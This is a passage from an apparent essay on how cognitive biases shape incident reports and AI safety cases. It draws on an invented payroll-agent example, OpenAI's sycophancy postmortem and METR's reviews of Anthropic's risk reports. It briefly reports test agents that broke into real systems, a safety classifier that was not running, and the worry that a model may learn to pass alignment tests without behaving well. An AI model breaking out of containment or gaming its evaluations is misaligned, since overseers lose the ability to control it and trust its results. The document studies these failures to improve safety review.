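| No evaluation before release specifically tracked sycophancy | Omission | Early | Routine |
| Trials with a small share of users didn't measure the right things | Omission | Early | Routine |
| The company launched the update although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Action | Late | Unclear |
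| The company relied too much on short-term feedback | Either | Early | Unclear |

The patterns predict that people would single out the launch decision, because it was the last thing anyone did before the harm. OpenAI did call it the wrong decision, but it was only one of six causes. Two of the others were gaps that already existed in the tests, which the action and exceptionality effects predict people will overlook. Releasing an update was also fairly ordinary. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

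The last row shows that a count of actions and omissions in incident reports is partly a count of habits of phrasing. In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and, in the same sentence, that it "did not fully account" for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. These are nearly the same mistake, described first as an action and then as an omission.

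The remedies are more one-sided. Apart from withdrawing the update, nearly all of them add or strengthen a check. OpenAI planned to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, add an optional test phase for users, give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its evaluations. Its first post had also promised more guardrails. A preference for additions would produce this pattern, but so would a reasonable response to having missed something in testing.

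A company explaining itself to the public may prefer describing missing tests to criticising a decision by its staff. Software engineers also have a tradition of writing about outages without blaming individuals, and Willison thought the second post read like a good example. With only one account, we can't separate these influences from the effect of what came easily to mind.

In its 2026 disclosure about test agents that reached real systems, Anthropic similarly traced the incidents to a fault in the test setup that existed before the agents acted, and most of the measures it named were checks it had not made. Because the last actor in such cases is a model, people may find it easiest to imagine the agent behaving differently. If the factory experiment carries over, a team that writes "If only the agent had stopped" would retrain the model, while a team that writes "If only the test environment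 had been closed" would improve containment. A team that writes only one of these sentences may neglect the other remedy.

### Recognising a near miss

Suppose the payroll company didn't have enough money in its account that Friday, so the bank rejected the file and the double payment never reached anyone. The agent, the colleague and the tests all failed in the same way. But the company has no angry customers and no obvious reason to investigate, and some of its staff may conclude that the safeguards worked.

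Incidents like this are much more common than accidents. Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), which describes a study of US airlines led by Peter Madsen. The airlines learned from accidents but missed lessons from near misses whose danger was less obvious. The researchers warned that near misses may be mistaken for successes, according to the aviation news site 50SKYSHADES.

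In an experiment by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people evaluated the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, even though the lucky manager had made the same decisions as the one who failed. In another of their experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't, apparently because they took each escape as evidence that the danger was small.

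Later work by the same researchers suggests that the way a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. People who understood it as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while those who understood it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The same incident could be described as "The bank rejected a faulty file" or as "4,000 people would have been paid twice if we had had more money in the account."

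Experienced people have this problem too. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports on research in which pilots judged decisions partly by how the flight turned out. They interpreted the events leading to a close call in much the same way as those leading to a safe landing.

People rarely correct this on their own, because they imagine better outcomes more readily than worse ones. Morris and colleagues add that an uneventful day gives people little reason to imagine an accident at all. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, therefore recommends doing it deliberately. In his method, *downward counterfactual analysis*, analysts take a real event and ask how it could have turned out worse, then how that version could have been worse still. For the payroll agent, the steps might be:

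1. The company has enough money in its account, and 4,000 people receive two payments.
2. It is the Friday before a public holiday, so nobody notices for four days and many people spend the money.
3. The agent applies the same change to every customer that uses this payment type, and 60,000 people receive two payments.
4. Several small customers can't cover the second payment and miss their rent or tax bills.

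Each step changes one thing that could plausibly have been different, so the analysts can reach an extreme scenario without imagining it all at once. The result is also harder to dismiss than an invented disaster because the analysts start from a real event.

Woo and others have applied the method to natural disasters and other hazards, but there appears to be no controlled test of whether it finds more or better scenarios than other methods. In the other research, players and readers who imagined how a good result could have been worse mostly changed something outside the main person's control. All four steps above do the same. A payroll team using this method might too, and never ask what would have happened if its engineers had been more careless.

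Imagining a worse outcome can also reassure people. A team can take "It could have been 60,000 people" as a warning or a consolation, and the pilots learned only from thinking about how things could have gone better. After considering how an incident could have been worse, the team therefore also needs to consider how it could have gone better. In the scenario with 60,000 payments, it would ask what could prevent that outcome, such as a limit on how many payments the agent can change in one release.

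### Judging the past by what came later

After an incident, the warning signs look clearer than they did before. *Hindsight bias* is the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three forms in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of a field with more than 800 papers. People misremember their own predictions ("I said it would happen"), think the event was inevitable ("it had to happen"), or believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen").

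The payroll company should use what it now knows about the missing test to plan for the future. But using that hindsight to judge the colleague is a mistake, because on Friday the change looked like dozens of others. Incident reports usually combine planning and judgment, often in the same paragraph.

Explaining an event tends to strengthen hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that people find an outcome more inevitable when they can tell a clear causal story about it, and that even a surprising outcome can seem more inevitable if they manage to explain it. They also describe the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people looking ahead can see that many causes might lead to many outcomes, but tend to trace a past event to just a few causes. A good incident report may therefore make the incident seem easier to foresee than it was.

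Roese and Vohs conclude that asking people to consider other explanations for what happened can reduce the bias. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that asking for many explanations could backfire. Coming up with a long list is hard, and people take the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives.

A later experiment by two of the same researchers shows the effect in people who had just succeeded or failed themselves. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz asked 227 psychology students about their chances in a real exam. Some answered four weeks beforehand. Others answered right after getting their grades, saying what they would have predicted, and most of them first listed either 3 or 12 reasons why they might have done well or badly. Before the exam, students who listed nothing put their chances at an average of 8.2 on an eleven-point scale. These are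 the averages afterwards:

| Task after getting the grade | Students who did well | Students who did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Listed nothing | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| 3 reasons they might have got the opposite result | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 12 reasons they might have got the opposite result | 9.2 | 5.0 |

Students who listed nothing showed the usual hindsight bias: success looked more likely than it had originally to those who had done well (9.5) and less likely to those who had done badly (6.6). Successful students who thought of three ways they could have failed overcorrected, with an estimate of 6.7, well below the original 8.2. Those who thought of twelve ways showed almost the full bias.

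An incident analysis is more like the right-hand column, where the results are less encouraging. Asking students who had failed for three reasons why they might have done well made practically no difference to how predictable their failure looked to them. Asking for twelve made it look more predictable than if they had listed none. The groups averaged only about 11 students each, so the exact figures are uncertain, and different students answered before and after the exam.

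These results don't necessarily conflict with the research on listing objectives, where challenging people to add more items helped. That research counted what people found, while Sanna and Schwarz measured how predictable the outcome seemed. A payroll team looking for causes should probably keep going after the easy ones run out. But the effort of making a long list could bias the team's judgment of whether the colleague should have noticed the error, so it would be better to leave that question to people who weren't involved in the search.

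Psychologists usually measure hindsight bias by asking one group to judge an event knowing the outcome and another to judge it without knowing. The payroll company could use a similar method as a more direct check. It could put the faulty change among nine harmless ones and give all ten to engineers at another office who haven't heard about the double payment, with as much time as the colleague had that Friday. If only one in eight of them spots the error, the company has no good grounds for writing in its report that the colleague should have spotted it. Even this test is a little too easy, because people who know they are taking part in an exercise tend to look harder.

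## Writing and reviewing a safety case

After the double payment, the payroll company adds the missing test and wants to keep its agent running. Its largest customer asks for a safety case first, so two engineers start writing an explanation of why the agent is safe. Doing so may make them more confident before they gather any evidence, because explaining how something could happen tends to make it seem more likely. Besides Carroll's election study, *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites examples of this effect involving sports and people's own future performance.

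### A small case for the payroll agent

The engineers' main claim is that the agent will not cause more than $1 million in wrong payments in the coming year. Four narrower claims support it. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The threat model covers every way the agent could cause serious harm | A list of 40 failures, from a premortem and a guide-word review | Anything missing from the list is minor |
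| 2. The automated tests stop most faulty changes | They caught 45 of 50 planted faults | Real faults resemble planted ones |
| 3. Engineers catch most faulty changes | They caught 48 of 50 planted faults | Engineers read as carefully on an ordinary day |
| 4. A payment limit contains any error that still gets through | It blocked 19 of 20 oversized test payrolls | A serious error makes the payroll unusually large |

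The team chose the planted faults from its own list, so the evidence for claims 2 to 4 covers only failures that somebody had thought of. The safety case must rely on claim 1 for all other failures.

Suppose the agent rounds overtime down and each of 60,000 people loses $1.50 a month. That is about $1.1 million a year, which makes the main claim false. Yet every figure in the evidence column could be correct. The failure isn't on the list, so nobody planted a fault like it, and no single payroll is large enough to reach the limit.

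### Claiming that the list is complete

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". The company spends about two pages on this claim, compared with twelve on the claim that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. A short argument can still be good, and the threat model itself appears earlier in the report. But if the seventh claim is wrong, even good evidence for the others may be about the wrong dangers.

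METR (2026) found a gap of this kind in Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. Anthropic argued in one section that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR pointed out that this argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before automating it fully. The omission fits Kahneman and Tversky's guess that people underrate gradual change. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Anthropic looked for automation because its policy has a threshold for automation.

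The action effect and norm theory both apply to the completeness claim, because a safety case inherits the gaps in its threat model. If the payroll team's list omits tests nobody wrote and arrangements nobody questions, the safety case will omit them too. It will also make the gap harder to see, because it asserts that the list is complete, which the threat model did not.

A search for past failures can be incomplete in the same way. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security tests where it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The first search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened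 the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The wider search is much better evidence because it relied less on the company's beliefs about which tests were connected. The payroll team could similarly check a random sample of all payslips rather than only those from releases it considers risky.

### Assuming normal use

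Claim 3 rests on a trial in which engineers missed 2 of 50 faults. Even if nothing about their work changes, that result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The larger problem is that the agent proposed 10 changes a day during the trial and may now propose 60.

Norm theory suggests that engineers who have reviewed changes in the same way for months will probably take their own care for granted. An agent that proposes one more change each week never produces an unusual event to draw their attention.

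The best-known failure of a safety case has some of these features. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The parts of the design that made this possible were decades old, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently led work on a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers. People had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years.

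That long record was real evidence that the design didn't usually cause fires, which made the assumption tempting, but it didn't show that a fire was impossible.

Assumptions about AI safeguards can fail less noticeably. From May 2025, Anthropic released models with classifiers meant to block help with building biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Someone assessing the safeguard could have tested the classifiers thoroughly and still missed this, because testing how well a classifier works doesn't show which conversations it runs on. A single lapse like this could have many causes and isn't evidence of a bias. But because it was an omission that lasted eleven months, a reviewer looking for unusual events would have had little to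 notice.

### Counting safeguards as independent

In the payroll trials, the tests missed 10% of the planted faults and the engineers missed 4%. If the two fail independently, the chance that a fault gets past both is 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4%. With 100 faulty changes a year, one would reach customers about every two and a half years.

Now suppose that 2% of all faults come from mistakes in the company's written payment rules. The tests and the engineers both rely on those rules, so they always miss these faults. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 4%, but the share of faults that gets past both rises to about 2.2%, or roughly two a year, more than five times the first estimate.

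Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal the difference, since the scores are the same either way. The company would have to give both safeguards the same faults and count how many got past both. Even with 50 faults, there would be about a one in three chance of seeing no joint failures. People who plant faults usually do it by breaking the written rules, so they would be unlikely to plant one where the rules themselves are wrong.

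None of the main mutability patterns directly predicts this mistake. The closest is that people often imagine undoing an event by changing one thing and leaving everything else alone, so an engineer who imagines the tests failing may picture the review working as usual. But Rips's participants reasoned backwards from a failed component to its causes, which is how someone would discover a shared cause. The more likely explanation is practical, since multiplying two numbers is easy and companies rarely have data on how often their safeguards fail together.

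The four incidents in Anthropic's security tests also had a shared cause. The same outside partner built all the tests involved. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released versions, which is standard in such tests and presumably reasonable when the tests are cut off from the internet. These tests were connected to it, so the models' instructions were wrong and a layer of protection was missing at the same time.

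### Confirmation bias and incentives

Some problems in safety cases have little to do with imagination. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to judge that evidence too kindly. METR found that Anthropic's February report counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Avoiding that mistake took no imagination, because the blank was visible. It could have been a simple slip, but it favoured the company. METR considered the survey weak evidence in any case because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

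Incentives can have the same effect without anyone holding a mistaken belief. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had presented the Nimrod work as complete while about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved knew about those hazards, so a better brainstorming method would not have helped.

The payroll company could try to tell these explanations apart. If mutability is the problem, the engineers will overlook routine failures and omissions even when reviewing a rival's agent they want to criticise. If it is confirmation bias, engineers who distrust the agent will make the opposite mistake and give too much weight to each error it makes. If it is incentives, the mistakes will mostly favour release, and there should be fewer of them when the writers have nothing to gain from the release. All three probably affect real safety cases, but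 a different person has to fix each one. A list of prompts may help with the first, while only management can do much about the last.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports are among the few detailed outside assessments of an AI developer's argument that its models are safe. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's August argument. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

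Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the rating was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

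METR's reviewers could not check much of this themselves, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after Anthropic's comments and says that none of its conclusions changed. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply.

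In safety-case terms, METR accepted the main claim but doubted much of the argument for it. That matters for the next model because an argument from limited ability gets weaker as models improve, while one from good safeguards might not. Models' limits are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

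METR's review of the February report had a similar outcome. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared later, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

For a review published in November, Anthropic gave METR far more information. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.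 METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outside readers can't check the redacted evidence for defeaters.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks auditors need more than access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to talk about auditing safety cases, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. For example, it is hard to tell whether a model does well on an alignment test because it is well behaved or because it learned in training to do well on such tests.

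### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, objects to the basic purpose of a safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Safety engineers traditionally assume that the system can cause harm and look for ways it might, which protects better against confirmation bias. She also objects to writing the argument after the important design decisions have been made, and she found little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

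Supporters of safety cases accept much of this. Tim Kelly, who did a lot to develop the diagrams that many safety cases use, listed common failings in *Are 'Safety Cases' Working?* (2008). One was the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write to justify a design they already have. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have the people who run the equipment write them. He also suggested renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming that the equipment was safe.

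The main defence of safety cases is that the alternatives also depend on arguments, but unwritten ones. An inspector who ticks off a list of required tests is assuming that passing those tests makes the system safe. In a safety case, someone has to write that assumption down, so critics can challenge it. For example, the table for the payroll agent includes the assumption that "a serious error makes the payroll unusually large", which is plainly doubtful once written down.

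The two sides differ less than they seem to. Leveson wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, and most supporters of safety cases would want to include what the engineers find. They disagree about whether someone who is writing an argument for safety can also do that search properly. Psychology and several embarrassing cases give Leveson's prediction good support, but it seems that nobody has tested it directly by having some teams write safety cases and others do only a hazard analysis, then comparing the failures they missed.

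### Searching for defeaters

Supporters' most developed answer to the charge of confirmation bias is to make doubt part of the safety case. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute describe three kinds of defeater. The examples below apply them to the claim that engineers catch most faulty changes.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
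|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Last month, engineers approved most of the faulty changes they saw |
| Undermining | The evidence | Somebody had told the engineers which week the trial would take place |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | Engineers can spot planted faults without being able to spot the agent's own |

To use the method, a reviewer asks what could be wrong with each claim, each piece of evidence and each step between them. The team must then answer each of these doubts, called defeaters, with more evidence, change the claim, or admit that the doubt remains. If the doubt is that people were tipped off about a trial, the team could repeat the trial without warning anyone.

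Undercutting defeaters are probably the hardest to think of, because nothing is wrong with the evidence itself. An unimagined failure also does the most damage when it is this kind of defeater. In the overtime example, the team could answer every doubt about the trial's honesty without asking whether it covered the right faults.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes defeaters central to the case. It calls for a case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. It also recommends keeping defeaters in the document after the team has answered them, so that a later reviewer can see what people worried about and judge whether the answers still hold. This would help the payroll company when the agent goes from 10 changes a day to 60.

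Counting answered defeaters can be misleading, though, because the count includes only the doubts that somebody thought of. A fault tree without a catch-all branch has the same weakness. If reviewers raise nine doubts and the team resolves eight, the case looks nearly finished, however many doubts the reviewers missed. A team whose reviewers think of only three easy doubts will get a perfect score by resolving those three.

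Language models may be able to suggest other defeaters. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues asked models to find defeaters for two systems: the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beams, and a small drone. The models found some of the defeaters that experts had already identified, as well as feasible new ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many new defeaters people would have found in the same time, or whether answering the models' suggestions would make either system safer.

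In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They used models to simulate a panel of experts, which estimated how much confidence each part of the argument deserved. Confidence was hard to quantify, but the attempt helped them improve the case. They also suggest a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

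Developers have started using models to review their own documents. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's short review of the risk assessment. Unlike most human reviewers, a model can read 186 pages without getting bored. But the developer whose work is under review also trained the model, and different language models often give similar answers to open questions, so a second model's agreement should count for less than a second person's. No published experiment seems to have compared people, models, and people using models on the same safety case. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by removing some known defeaters from an old case and counting how many each group finds.

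### Considering the opposite

Telling reviewers to be objective is the easiest remedy, but it probably doesn't work. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite findings on whether it deters murder. People usually find the study they agree with more convincing and end up surer of their original view. Asking participants to be as unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, made little difference.

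Another group received a more specific instruction, to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This largely removed the bias. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, drawing attention to the opposite possibility also worked better than asking people to be fair.

A payroll reviewer could ask, "If the engineers had missed 20 of the 50 planted faults, would we still think this was a good trial?" If the team would have objected after that result that the faults were unrealistic, it should raise the same objection now.

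Hirt and Markman list other experiments in which versions of this method reduced overconfidence, hindsight bias and the effect of explaining an outcome. There is also some evidence that it helps experienced people. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low suggested price. The suggestion influenced them less if they first gave reasons why it might be wrong. However, valuing a car is very different from reviewing a safety case, and the experts had only a single number to argue against.

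A safety case often has no clear opposite. The alternative to "the agent is safe" could be a sudden disaster, a slow accumulation of errors, or a system that is safe for large customers but not small ones. Hirt and Markman tested whether people have to consider the exact opposite or any different outcome is enough.

In their first experiment, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw how each had answered a test of whether they preferred risky or cautious actions. The answers were evenly balanced, so the material gave no reason to link risk-taking with success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why risk-taking might make no difference. Other students explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group did maths problems. All the students then estimated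 the true relationship between risk-taking and success on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

| What students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 8.24 |
| Only why risk-takers might be worse | 5.87 |
| Only why it might make no difference | 8.10 |
| Only why risk-takers might be better | 10.12 |
| Any two of the three | 8.24 to 8.93, depending on the pair |

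Explaining one possibility moved the ratings by about two points in either direction. Explaining a second removed nearly all of that effect, regardless of which possibility it was or which came first. Students who explained "better" and then "no difference" averaged 8.38, and those who explained "worse" and then "no difference" averaged 8.24. If students had averaged the effects of their two explanations, the first group's ratings would have been clearly higher than the second's.

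They weren't just confused either, because they were as confident in their ratings as everyone else. Hirt and Markman concluded that a second explanation makes people realise that the outcome is less predictable than they thought, so they consider other possibilities themselves. The students' written reasons support this. Those who had explained two relationships mentioned 1.58 relationships on average, compared with 1.29 for those who had explained one, and they were about as likely to mention a relationship they hadn't explained as one they had.

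However, the control group mentioned 1.55, so the second explanation only brought people back to where they would have been if nobody had asked them to explain anything. It didn't make them any more open-minded or move them to the 7 that the balanced material implied. They presumably kept their existing beliefs about firefighters, which may have been true.

For the payroll engineers, this suggests that explaining how the agent could fail would cancel some of the confidence they gained from explaining why it is safe, but wouldn't necessarily correct a mistaken belief they already held. A second experiment confirmed that the alternative outcome people explain doesn't have to be the exact opposite, and a third found that its plausibility affects how well the method works. A reviewer may therefore do more good by asking the team to explain how the agent might miscalculate overtime than how it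 might bring down the banking system.

### Getting groups to ask for missing data

Other methods try to change how people think before they see the evidence. Two of the main studies tested this with the same classroom exercise, about a motor-racing team deciding whether to compete on a cold day. The team's engine has failed in several earlier races. Temperature doesn't seem to matter if people look only at those races. If they also ask for data on the races without engine failures, they can see that cold weather makes failure much more likely.

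The exercise is a disguised version of the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers and engineers discussed the earlier launches in which the rocket's seals were damaged, but did not properly compare them with the launches that had no damage. All seven astronauts died. The table of the payroll agent's 205 releases shows the kind of comparison they needed.

In *The Debiasing Effect of Counterfactual Mind-Sets* (Kray and Galinsky, 2003), small groups did this exercise after reading an unrelated story. In one version, a woman at a concert changes seats shortly before a prize draw, which makes it easy to think about how things could have turned out differently. Groups that read this kind of story were more likely to look for information that could prove them wrong, and made better decisions as a result.

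It is surprising that a story about a concert would affect an engineering decision, and experiments of this type have often been hard to reproduce. This one seems to have no large preregistered replication. *Thinking Within the Box* (Kray, Galinsky and Wong, 2006) later reported that counterfactual thinking made people better at seeing connections between things in front of them but less creative at producing new ideas. If that holds for safety work, such an exercise might help reviewers check the payroll team's evidence but make it harder for them to think of failures that aren't on the list.

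Training people to recognise biases has stronger support. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a computer game and an instructional video, each used only once. The game let players make biased judgments, then gave them personal feedback and more practice. In two experiments covering six biases, including confirmation bias, the game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by at least 19% both times.

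The tests after the training were much like the training itself, so people may have learned to recognise that type of question. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried to rule this out in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave the game to 290 graduate students on professional courses, who also did the racing exercise as part of their studies. Nobody told the students that the two were connected. Some played the game before the exercise and others after it, depending on their timetable. Sellier and colleagues report that those who had already played were 29% less likely to choose to race, which was the worse option.

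This is the most relevant result for a reviewer of safety cases, because people applied the training without a reminder to a decision based on a real accident. But the study grouped participants by timetable rather than at random, and they were business students making a choice on paper. It also used the same racing problem as Kray and Galinsky. If that problem is unusually easy to solve once people think of asking for more data, both results would overstate how much these methods help elsewhere. Neither study tested whether people list more failures, so they are evidence about confirmation bias and not about mutability.

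### Comparing hypotheses in a table

Intelligence agencies have a method for the same purpose called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, checks each piece of evidence against every explanation, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

Suppose the payroll company's safety case relies on six months without a complaint about the agent. A reviewer could compare three explanations:

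| Evidence | The safeguards work | Small errors go unnoticed | The support desk fixes errors by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complaints reached the engineers | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| An audit of 2,000 payslips found 11 small errors | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| The support desk has no record of manual corrections | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |

The table shows that the team's main evidence, the lack of complaints, fits all three explanations equally well. The audit distinguishes between them better, but the reviewer should still be careful with the last row, since a support worker who fixes errors informally might not record them.

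Researchers have tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on the professionals it was meant for, which is unusual for these methods, and the results are disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a known probability for each answer. Those who used it often skipped steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

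One possible reason is that people using the method reject explanations without a rule for how much each piece of evidence should count. The 11 errors in the audit might be nearly conclusive, or they might come from a payroll clerk who typed in the wrong hours, but they would get the same mark in the table either way. A reviewer using the table could ask how much more likely the evidence would be under one explanation than another, which is closer to how probability works.

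Someone also has to think of an explanation before it can become a column in the table. If nobody on the payroll team knows that the support desk corrects errors, the table will lack the third explanation, however carefully the team works on the other two.
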